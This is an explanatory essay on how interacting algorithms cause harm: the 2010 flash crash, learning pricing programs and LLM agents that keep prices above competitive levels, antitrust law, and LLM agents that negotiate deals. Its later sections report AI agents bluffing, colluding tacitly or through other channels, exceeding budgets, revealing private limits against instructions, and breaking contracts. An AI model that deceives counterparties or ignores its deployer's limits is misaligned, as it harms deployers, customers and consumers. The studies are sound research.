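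For a share that had been at $40, the cut-off was $16. An investor whose order sold it at $15 got the share back, but one whose order sold it at $17 did not, and was left $23 worse off if the price returned to $40. Both investors may have made the same mistake with the same kind of order, and the second lost money only because the price hadn't fallen far enough.

Cancellation also hurt some buyers. Someone who bought the share at $10 and kept it lost only a bargain. But suppose the buyer had resold it at $20. The exchanges would cancel the purchase and let the resale stand, so the buyer would owe a share they no longer had. If they had to replace it at $40, they would lose $20 instead of making $10. A trading firm that fears this outcome has a reason to stop buying in a crash, when the market most needs buyers.

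Cancelling the trades rescued short sellers as well as small investors in a panic. A short seller doesn't own the share and must buy or borrow it to deliver. Short sales made up about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 p.m. and about 90% in the next five minutes, according to the CFTC and SEC. Someone who sells a $40 share short for a penny and then has to buy it back loses almost $40. The later joint report nevertheless traced many of the extreme trades to orders from retail customers. Both findings can be true if brokers themselves sold short to fill their customers' orders.

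The 60% rule was quick to apply because the exchanges didn't have to find out what anyone had believed or intended, as a court applying the law of mistake would. But investors could not have known the cut-off when they traded, and the CFTC and SEC concluded that the procedure should be more consistent, transparent and predictable.

### Was the cause ever understood?

Scholz treats the flash crash as an example of something nobody understands. She writes that no market or political event triggered it and that the SEC could not name a cause in its report. In her view, the mechanism was still not fully understood years later, partly because many of the algorithms were proprietary.

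That describes the preliminary findings of May 2010, which offered working hypotheses, better than it describes the September report she cites. The later report described a nervous market, identified a large sale and followed its effects from futures to shares. In a statement quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro, Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report* (2010), Schapiro said that the report "identifies what happened". Scholz's claim that people do not fully understand the mechanism is better supported, since researchers still disagree about how much each part contributed.

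The most detailed study of the futures market is *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which account was on each side. They identified accounts that traded heavily without building large positions, and divided these intermediaries into high-frequency traders and slower market makers. Then they compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price.

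The high-frequency traders behaved the same way during the crash as on the three days before, but the market makers did not. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days, or 8% of the 75,000 that the mutual fund company wanted to sell. They relate this to an economic theory in which a sudden sale can crash a market without any bad news, because intermediaries will take on only a limited amount of risk before demanding a much lower price.

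This makes it harder to blame the crash on fast programs suddenly going wrong. The traders usually bought while prices were rising and sold while they were falling. That may do little harm on an ordinary day but be dangerous when one seller has 75,000 contracts to sell. However, the study can't show how far prices would have fallen without high-frequency traders, and it covers only the futures market, not the markets where the trades at a penny happened.

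It also weakens Scholz's point about proprietary software. The researchers learned much about what the algorithms did without reading their code, because they could see who had traded what and when. The trading firms could not have done the same, since the exchange doesn't reveal who placed each order.

The role of the mutual fund company is less certain. Nanex, a firm that sells market data, argued that the company's algorithm never submitted orders that would execute immediately, which would make it a more passive seller than the official account suggests. But Menkveld and Yueshen, whose study Kirilenko and colleagues discuss, found that about half of its orders would execute immediately. They also suggested that the usual link between the futures and the main exchange-traded fund may have broken down during the crash. Another group found warning signs in futures trading patterns hours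 before the crash, which suggests that the market was fragile before the large sale began.

In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader whom the joint report had not mentioned. Working from his parents' house in London, he had used a program to place large orders to sell E-mini contracts and cancel them before anyone could accept. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders believe that more selling is coming. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. The authorities said that his orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May. His plea doesn't establish how much of the fall he caused, and he had used similar methods on many other days when no crash followed.

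Sarao's program did what he wanted, so his orders were manipulation rather than emergence. Even if they contributed to the crash, their effect depended on how other people's algorithms responded. The strongest case for calling the crash emergent is that explaining it requires several of these factors together, and nobody controlled more than one.

### Many algorithms that do the same thing

The booksellers followed different rules and reacted to each other. Prices can also become extreme when many traders follow the same rule. Stop-loss orders are the simplest example, and the CFTC and SEC investigated whether they had set off a chain reaction on 6 May.

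Suppose investors have placed one stop-loss order at every whole dollar below $50, and each sale lowers the price by 50 cents. If bad news brings the share down to $48, the order at $48 triggers a sale, the price drops to $47.50 and the selling stops. If each sale lowers the price by a full dollar instead, the sale at $48 triggers the order at $47, which triggers the one at $46, and so on. The orders are the same in both cases, but each sale lowers the price further in the second because fewer people are willing to buy.

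The same concern applies to trading software that learns from data. Imagine 100 firms, each with a program that sells heavily on 5% of days. If the programs are independent, about five firms sell on a typical day, and more than 20 practically never sell on the same day. If all the firms use the same model and the same data, all 100 sell on the same 5% of days. Either way, each firm would see its own program sell on 5% of days, so testing that program more thoroughly wouldn't reveal the danger.

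In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react similarly to stress, which would amplify shocks. The committee had not found that AI had caused a crash of this kind. Trading systems built on language models might be especially prone to this problem, because a few companies supply most of the leading models and many firms could use the same one. Different instructions and data might still lead them to different decisions.

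Programs can behave alike without sharing a model. The high-frequency traders of 2010 worked for competing firms, but as a group they tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. A regulator with account-level records can detect such a pattern, as Kirilenko and colleagues did, but only by looking at the firms together.

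## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The booksellers' prices rose until somebody noticed how absurd they were, but a price that settles 20% above the competitive level looks ordinary to customers, and the seller is happy with it. In simulations, pairs of learning algorithms often settle at prices like this, although nobody told them to and they can communicate only through their prices. Economists broadly agree on that result but disagree about why it happens and whether it happens much outside simulations.

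### Why sellers undercut each other

Most of the experiments use the same small model of a market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to supply, and both set their prices at the same moment, period after period. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of customers who buy from the first seller is

*w*(*p*₁) / (*w*(*p*₁) + *w*(*p*₂) + 1), where *w*(*p*) = *e*^(8 − 4*p*)

The weight *w* falls as the price rises, and the 1 stands for the option of buying from neither seller. With 1,000 potential customers in each period, the profits are as follows.

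| This seller's price | Rival's price | This seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $223 | $223 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $338 | $338 |
| $1.66 | $1.93 | $412 | $200 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because at that price neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, is $1.93. Economists call any price above the competitive one supracompetitive. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives the competitive and monopoly figures, and the undercutting row follows from the same formula.

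If both sellers charge $1.93, either can earn about $74 more in one period by cutting its price to $1.66. The cut becomes unprofitable if the rival reacts and both sellers charge $1.47 in the next period before returning to $1.93. The seller that made the cut loses $115 in that period, more than it gained. Economists call such a reaction a punishment, though the word describes only a pattern of prices and implies no intention. Many of them use the word "collusion" only when the prospect of punishment keeps prices high. Others use it for any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. Some of the disagreement below is about this choice of words.

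### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that keeps its estimates in a table. Each row is a situation and each column is a possible price. In this market, the situation is the pair of prices that the sellers charged in the previous period. A cell contains the estimated value, *Q*, of charging that price in that situation, counting future profits as well as the immediate one. After every period, the program revises the one cell it has just used:

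new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × best *Q*(*s*′)]

Here *s* is the situation, *p* the price the program charged and *π* the profit it earned. The new situation is *s*′, and "best *Q*(*s*′)" is the highest estimate in the row for *s*′. The learning rate, *α*, is the weight given to the latest experience. The discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of a dollar earned one period later.

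Take *α* = 0.15 and *δ* = 0.95. Both sellers charged $1.93 last time, and the program now tries $1.66, an action whose current estimate is $5,800. It earns $412, and the highest estimate in the new row is $5,500. The revised estimate is

0.85 × 5,800 + 0.15 × (412 + 0.95 × 5,500) = $5,776

The estimate falls by $24 because the cut led to a less valuable situation, even though the program has just earned more than it could at $1.93. If the rival tends to charge low prices after a cut, the program earns little in that situation, and repeated updates lower its estimate for cutting the price. The program can therefore learn to avoid price cuts without any code that describes how rivals react.

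Programmers call a program's occasional random choices exploration, and usually make them rarer over time. Q-learning reliably finds the best policy when it explores enough and its surroundings follow fixed rules. That guarantee no longer holds when the surroundings include a second program that is also learning. Each program's estimates are then based on how its rival used to behave, and nobody can prove in advance that the two will reach stable policies.

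### The 2020 experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran two such programs in this market. Each could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from about $1.43 to $1.97. Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and its table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

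In period *t*, a program picked its price at random with probability *e*^(−*βt*). In the version the researchers studied most closely, *β* was 0.000004, so this probability was still 67% after 100,000 periods but under 2% after a million. They ended a session once neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and nearly all of them settled, typically after between 400,000 and several million periods.

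To measure the outcome, they calculated a profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0% when the sellers earn competitive profits and 100% when they together earn as much as a monopolist would. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, it ranged from 70% to 90%. In the version with *β* = 0.000004, it averaged 85%, which in the example above would mean each seller earned about $320 per period instead of $223.

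Calvano and colleagues then changed the market one feature at a time.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies at random (strongest version) | 70% |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
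| Programs that care little about the future (*δ* = 0.35) | 16% |

The last row is close to competition, because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 options and rounding up to the next one would give a gain of about 12%. Programs with no memory of past prices also earned only slightly more than that. Sellers need memory to punish a price cut, and the threat of punishment deters them only if they care about future profits. These two results therefore suggested that the high prices depended on some kind of strategy.

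### Forcing a price cut

The code contains only the update rule and the exploration schedule, with nothing about punishing a rival. The researchers could also look up in the finished tables what each program would do after any pair of prices. But they found no recognisable pattern when they averaged the tables from different sessions, even among sessions that had settled on the same prices. Even with complete access to the programs, they had to run an experiment to find out what the programs had learned.

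The researchers took a pair of pricing programs that had settled and forced one to cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other program kept using its own table, and from the next period the first program went back to using its own table too.

The second program usually responded by lowering its price too, and both prices then rose back to their earlier levels, mostly within five to seven periods. When both programs had been charging $1.78, the second cut its price to about $1.54. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profits in more than 95% of cases. When the starting price was $1.78, the average reduction was 3% to 4%.

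After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further than that cut before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues thought this was hard to explain if prices were simply returning to their earlier level, whereas a punishment could well exceed the original cut. They concluded that the programs had learned to collude by trial and error.

### Slow learning and favourable settings

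One million periods is a long time in most markets. With a middling amount of exploration, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if sellers change prices every hour and about 19 months if they change them every minute. Calvano and colleagues accepted that speed was an open problem. They pointed out that profits start to rise well before the programs settle, that trading in financial markets is much faster, and that firms could train their programs in simulation before using them.

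Their test of the last idea gave a mixed result. They took programs that had settled, gave each one a new partner from another session, and switched exploration off. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. A firm might shorten the process by training in advance, but most of what a program had learned was useful only with its old partner.

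den Boer and colleagues object that firms would not wait for these profits. With a discount factor of 0.95, a dollar earned 100 periods from now is worth about half a cent today, so a gain that arrives after 400,000 periods is worth nothing to a firm with that objective. A firm that changes prices every few minutes would presumably discount much less from one period to the next. But Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning itself starts to fail when *δ* gets very close to 1.

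The results also depend on how the programs learn. In the experiment, a program updates its estimate of what a price will earn only for the price it charged. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had programs also work out what the other prices would have earned, and the programs' prices fell to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs which update one price at a time and explore at random do learn genuine collusion. But a firm that can estimate demand has good reason to use the extra information about other prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites another study that found no collusion among Q-learning programs if they explored enough.

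The final June 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the competitors use the same algorithm with the same settings and the same list of prices, and start at the same moment. Rivals would probably need a cartel agreement to match each other that closely. The paper also reports that the first alternative pricing rule tested performed better than Q-learning, so a sensible firm would have little reason to adopt Q-learning. It finds no grounds yet for competition agencies to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use software to carry out a cartel or write it with collusive intent.

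### Punishment or failed exploration?

Prices can also stay high because a program has stopped trying other prices. Suppose it tries $1.66 a few times early in training, while its rival is still experimenting and charging very little. The program earns little profit, so it records a low estimate for $1.66. By the time the rival has settled at a high price, exploration has nearly stopped, and the program never learns that cutting its price to $1.66 would now be more profitable. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggested that such insufficient exploration was one cause of "seemingly collusive" prices, and criticised the use of one-period price cuts as a test for punishment.

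den Boer and colleagues simplified the market to two possible prices, which let them examine the strategies directly. They showed that a fall in prices followed by a recovery, the pattern that Calvano and colleagues had taken for punishment, can also come from strategies that don't amount to collusion. In their simulations, many of the high prices had no collusive strategies behind them.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the original market with 15 prices, then switched learning off and examined each pair. Prices were high again, averaging roughly $1.78, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The programs also responded to a forced price cut as before, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

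They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. A rival that punishes price cuts has little reason to punish an increase. Yet in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the other program reacted as it would to a cut, dropping its price from about $1.78 to $1.51 before the pair recovered. In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 situations eventually led back to the same prices (or the same cycle of prices), so the pair would have recovered from any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that the tables' prices for situations off the usual path were scattered almost at random. That could explain why the programs overshoot after a small cut, because the size of the response would have little to do with the size of the cut.

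A punishment also has to make cheating unprofitable, and the evidence on this point is worse for the original reading. The best possible plan against each partner's finished table, allowing any sequence of prices instead of a single cut, earned on average 17.5% more than the program's own behaviour. Only one pair had both programs already doing as well as they could. Profitable price cuts were available all along, but the programs had stopped trying them.

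By contrast, Calvano and colleagues had reported that in about half of their sessions both programs responded optimally to each other along their usual path of prices, and that the average loss from failing to do so was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation let a program change one price and then return to its old strategy. The 2020 article's method fits that reading because it solves a system of linear equations, which is enough to calculate the value of a fixed strategy but not to find the best plan.

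Some doubts remain about the new test. Most of the pairs trained for a fixed two million periods instead of until they settled. When the researchers retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, so longer training may have closed part of the gap. The number of possible prices also matters. With 100 prices, the sellers' average price was about a quarter of the way up to the monopoly price. If both sellers charged that average, the profit gain would be about 37%, far below the 70% in the 2020 experiment. But the researchers kept the training time fixed as the table grew, so each cell was updated fewer times.

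Programs can learn real punishment in other conditions. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which Q-learning programs trained against each other and learned to punish a deviation for exactly one period. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can keep prices high with or without punishment, and gives sufficient conditions for each. The 2026 audit therefore doesn't settle what all pricing algorithms do, but failed exploration now seems the better explanation for the programs in the best-known experiment.

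Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but the programs' creators failed to foresee different things. A program that has learned to punish has a strategy nobody intended, and an investigator could find it by testing that program alone. In the 2026 audit, the high prices depended on pairing two programs that had trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched the finished programs with ones they had not trained with, prices fell to about 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Neither firm could therefore have found the high prices by examining only its own program.

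### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations can't show whether any of this happens in shops and petrol stations. The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. One developer was a2i Systems, a data analytics company. Petrol suits such software because stations may change their prices several times a day (Harrington 2024).

Nobody outside the companies knew which stations had bought the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred it from the prices. They looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in ways typical of an algorithm, and found that most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available.

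A station might buy the software because its local market was already changing, so simply comparing these stations with the rest could mislead. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on one station's local market.

Margins (the difference between a station's price and its costs) rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted it but rose by 28% when both did, according to a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, that increase would add almost 3 cents to the price.

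This result is persuasive because margins did not rise at stations without competitors. If the software had raised margins merely by estimating demand better, those stations should have gained too. Margins also did not change when only one of two rivals adopted the software, which suggests that the effect comes from the interaction of two algorithms.

The study doesn't show what the algorithms were doing. They may have learned to avoid price wars, or they may have reacted so quickly to every price cut that cutting became pointless, which requires no learning. Two rivals may also have bought the same product from the same supplier. Some stations counted as adopters may instead have changed their pricing for another reason. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, write cautiously in their own summary that adoption "may have softened competition".

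### Language models that set prices

A language model needs no training period in the market, which removes the main practical objection to the Q-learning experiments. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed agents built on GPT-4 in the same two-seller market. In each of 300 periods, an agent received its costs, a price ceiling, its own notes from the previous period, and the last 100 periods of prices and of its own sales and profits. It then wrote an explanation and new notes, and set a price. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer program.

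Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority and suggested exploring different strategies. One repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both sets of instructions led to prices above the competitive level. The set that repeated the profit goal led to substantially higher prices than the other, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to combined profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either set without thinking about competitors. The extra sentence about selling more at a lower price had its effect without giving the model new information, since agents whose instructions lacked it answered correctly when the researchers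 asked them about it.

To explain the difference, the researchers divided the agents' notes into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. The agents that charged more wrote about 60% of the 221. A model's stated reasons may be unrelated to its behaviour, so the researchers tested the connection. They reset past runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the price again. The price rose by about 5% of the difference between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount.

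Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to follow a rival's price changes, and they consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. The average response was small. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent lowered its own price in the next period by about 1 cent under the instructions that led to higher prices, and by about a fifth of a cent under the other instructions. These figures describe ordinary price movements, so the agents might react more strongly to a sudden large cut. Still, the figures suggest that the agents' reluctance to cut prices did more to keep prices high than actual retaliation did.

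The main experiment used a 2023 model in one simple market. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results still hold with GPT-5.2, with random changes in demand, and when the two sellers use different kinds of pricing agent. They also mention that airlines including Delta have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, though nobody has published a study like the German one for such tools.

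Sellers run by language models can divide a market among themselves as well as keep prices high. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which model-run firms chose how much of several goods to produce and came to specialise in different ones without communicating directly. When models can talk to competitors, they may propose a cartel. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models used other channels of communication to collude.

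### Laws that require an agreement

The main US law against price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law similarly covers agreements and concerted practices. Two petrol station owners who meet and decide to charge more are breaking the law. They usually aren't if each watches the other's sign and concludes that cutting prices would only start a price war, even if drivers pay just as much. Economists call the second case tacit collusion.

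Calvano and colleagues give two reasons for this leniency. People find tacit collusion very difficult to achieve, especially in markets with more than a few sellers, and a court would struggle to design a remedy, since it could hardly order a seller to ignore competitors' prices. Algorithms weaken the first reason if they can keep prices high more easily than people do, but the difficulty of designing a remedy remains.

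A lawyer has almost no hope of proving an agreement between firms whose pricing algorithms were trained separately, because the firms exchanged no messages and gave no instruction to collude. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) describes collusive rules that algorithms may learn without human intervention "or even knowledge". Even a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude may be told no, as Fish and colleagues were. In 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in the criminal antitrust section of the US Justice Department, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". His warning gives firms a reason to find out how their pricing software works, but two independent decisions still don't amount to an agreement.

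A court might look at the algorithm's behaviour instead. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of the industry, which was never possible with a human manager. Later research shows that this would be difficult. Economists with full access to both programs spent six years arguing over whether a fall in prices was a punishment, and the answer depended on which price changes they tried. A program might also price competitively when tested without the program it usually competes against, so the test could miss the collusion.

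Cartels that merely use software are much easier to deal with, because there is an ordinary agreement to prove. Recent cases and statutes are closer to this situation than to algorithms that learn to keep prices high on their own. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The complaint alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their leases, and that the software used it to recommend rents to all of them. The alleged wrong was the sharing of data through a common supplier, and it did not depend on how complex RealPage's formula was. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' non-public data to generate recommendations, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

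California passed a law in 2025 on common pricing algorithms, which it defines as methods that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data to influence a price. Using one is illegal if it is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade or if someone coerces another business into adopting the recommended price. The law also makes conspiracy cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

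New York's 2025 law applies only to rented homes. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several owners. It goes further than California's law because a landlord can break the New York law by following the recommendation, without any meeting or promise.

Neither law would apply to the sellers in the Q-learning experiment if each firm had built its own program and used only its rival's public prices, because there would be no common tool, no confidential data and no agreement. The German stations would be a harder case under California's law if two rivals had used the same supplier. Their software might count as a common pricing algorithm, but someone would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

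## Language-model agents that negotiate deals

The language models in the pricing experiments could only set a price and wait for customers. An agent that negotiates can also bluff, make promises, and agree to terms it then fails to keep, so it has many more ways to do something its deployer never asked for.

Programs could bluff before anyone used large language models for bargaining. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained small neural networks to negotiate in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each player saw how many points each item was worth to itself but not to the other, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The programs first learned to imitate several thousand negotiations between people, then practised against another program and learned from the points they won.

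Some of the programs began to ask for items that were worth nothing to them, and later gave these up as if making a concession. For example, a player that values the books highly and the hat at zero might demand both, then give up the hat in return for all the books. Lewis and colleagues had not designed this tactic. People bluff in the same way, though, so the programs may have copied it from the human negotiations and kept it because it won points. The objective encouraged bluffing because it rewarded points and did not penalize dishonesty. In a real sale, the bluff would have helped the deployer and harmed the counterparty.

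In the same research, the programs' messages also unexpectedly drifted away from English when both programs in a pair kept learning, because the reward did not depend on grammatical sentences. This result made the research famous. The researchers solved the problem by letting only one of the two programs learn.

### From instructions to delivery

People who deploy current agents write instructions instead of designing a reward. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a used car that a dealer lists at $20,000, and the dealer also uses an agent.

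| Step | In the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Get me the best price you can" | The agent lies or breaks a promise because no instruction forbids it |
| Private limits | The customer can spend $18,000, and the dealer paid $15,000 | The agent reveals its limit or ignores it |
| Messages | The agents exchange arguments and prices | The agent invents a rival offer, or keeps haggling long after the other side has named its final price |
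| Proposal | The dealer's agent offers the car at $17,200 with new tyres | The written terms leave out something the agents discussed |
| Acceptance | The customer's agent agrees | The agent takes the first tolerable offer, or one that leaves its deployer worse off |
| Performance | The customer pays and the dealer hands over the car | The agent withholds the payment or the car |

An ordinary program can check every price against the $18,000 limit before accepting it. If the limit appears only in a language model's instructions, it is one sentence among many that influence the next message, and nothing prevents the model from agreeing to $18,500. The text the model uses to write its messages to the dealer also contains its deployer's secrets.

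It can even be unclear whether an agent has accepted a deal. "That works for me, let me just check the paperwork" might be a yes or a delay. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used another model, GPT-4o, to judge from each reply whether the buyer had agreed. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) required the customer's agent to mark its acceptance explicitly, and the software treated any reply it could not interpret as ordinary conversation. Requiring a mark seems safer for a business, since a garbled reply cannot commit it to anything.

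### Weaker agents get worse deals

Zhu and colleagues studied what happens when buyer and seller use agents of different quality. They collected the list prices of 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and property) and had GPT-4o estimate what each had cost the seller. Both agents received the list price, and the buyer's agent also received its budget and the seller's agent the cost. The buyer's agent opened each negotiation, which could last up to 30 rounds. Nine models, none newer than the spring of 2025, each played both roles against every model, including itself. With 50 of the products and five budgets for each, there were 20,250 negotiations in total.

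To estimate how much a weak agent costs its deployer, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that all the relevant pairs had completed. The table shows some of the results.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from list price | Price paid, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
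| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

A buyer with a weak agent would pay about $400 too much for a $20,000 car and would probably never find out, because the buyer sees only the deal the agent made.

Sellers with weak agents did much worse than the table suggests. Zhu and colleagues write that these sellers earned up to 14% less, but the figure measures sale price, not profit. If a product cost the seller $80 and would have sold for $100, selling it for 14% less cuts the profit by 70%, from $20 to $6.

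The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's in the wider comparison. Replacing the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while replacing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. A merchant therefore had more to gain from a better agent than a customer did. But holding out for a high price was not enough to earn the most money. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate as a seller but closed few deals, and GPT-4.1 made the most overall, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

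The exact percentages deserve little weight. GPT-3.5 was already old when the experiment took place, and the average price between two strong agents was over $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties dominate the comparison of prices. The general pattern is more convincing because it also appeared among six versions of one model that differed in size, with the larger versions getting better deals in both roles. Every agent was told to get the best price it could, so nothing in the instructions called for unequal results. The deployer of the weaker agent bore the loss, and the counterparty gained the same amount.

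### Deals the deployer had ruled out

In that experiment, buyers' agents were instructed to accept a deal only if it was within budget, and sellers' agents were instructed not to sell below cost. Some of the budgets ruled out any deal that met both limits, and in those cases the agents should have walked away. For example, if a car cost the dealer $10,000 and the buyer has only $8,000, any price breaks at least one of the limits, and a sale at $9,000 breaks both.

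The models did not always stay within their price limits. As a buyer, the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models did so in 0.4% to 4.8%. As sellers, the nine models sold below cost in 0.3% to 7.9% of cases. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall but exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Some of these apparent breaches may be errors by the model that judged whether the buyer had accepted.

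Generous budgets caused a different problem. When a buyer could spend 20% more than the list price, some agents paid more than the list price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked about the budget early on. The buyer's agent revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller's agent raised its price to match. The DeepSeek models and the newer OpenAI models avoided this mistake.

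Agents with large budgets also bargained less. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. Part of that difference is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price cannot make a permitted purchase without a discount. But in the conversations, agents also tended to accept any offer that fit the budget, so a customer who gives an agent access to a full bank account might pay more than necessary.

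All of these failures hurt the deployer, and the instructions expressly forbade the worst of them. The seller gains when a buyer's agent pays more than the list price, and the buyer gains when a seller's agent sells below cost.

More recent models also accept deals they should refuse. Sajja and Zimmermann tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on a contract between a caterer and a customer. The agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on prices, five deliveries and six payments. They reached an agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. In about 15% of the contracts, at least one side was not expected to do better than it would with no deal.

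Most of the problems occurred when the caterer's supplies were very unreliable. In that version of the game, a caterer who pays for six units of an ingredient receives three, four, five or six of them with equal probability. The average is 4.5, so each usable unit costs a third more than its listed price. A pizza's ingredients cost $6 on average at the listed prices, but about $8 with these losses included. A caterer's agent that sells pizzas at $7 without accounting for the losses therefore loses about $1 on each instead of making $1.

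A careful lawyer would add a clause about what happens if a delivery falls short, but the agents did so only when the instructions suggested it, and these clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil. A simple program that began with ambitious demands and gradually lowered them got better results than the language models. The models were instructed to maximise their expected gain, so in agreeing to these bad contracts they clearly failed to do what the deployer wanted.

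### The first offer wins

In a marketplace, an agent also has to choose whom to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study this. Customers' agents looked for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and businesses' agents answered them. An agent could search, send and read messages, make a formal proposal, or pay. Customers' agents did not initially know which businesses could meet a request or at what price, and businesses' agents did not know the customers' budgets.

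The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers only when the search worked perfectly, and their results became much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues calculated that this made answering quickly 10 to 30 times more advantageous for a business than offering better quality.

People also settle for the first acceptable restaurant, which is often sensible because looking further takes time. An agent can read another proposal in seconds, so it has much less reason to settle. Settling hurt customers most, along with businesses that had better offers but slower software. The agents' instructions did not encourage it, since their task was to get the best result for the customer. If real agents chose the same way, businesses would have good reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food.

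The restaurants, contractors and customers were all fictional, and the models date from October 2025 or earlier. Newer models may compare offers more patiently.

### Agents that break their agreements

In a test separate from the negotiations, Sajja and Zimmermann examined whether models would deliver and pay as a contract required. They gave each of their three models 180 software-generated catering contracts to perform as either the customer or the caterer. The counterparty was a program that kept its side of the contract for as long as the model did.

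The table shows how often the model was the first to break the contract. The last row shows the results for a program that tried to do as well as possible without breaking it.

| Model | As customer | As caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
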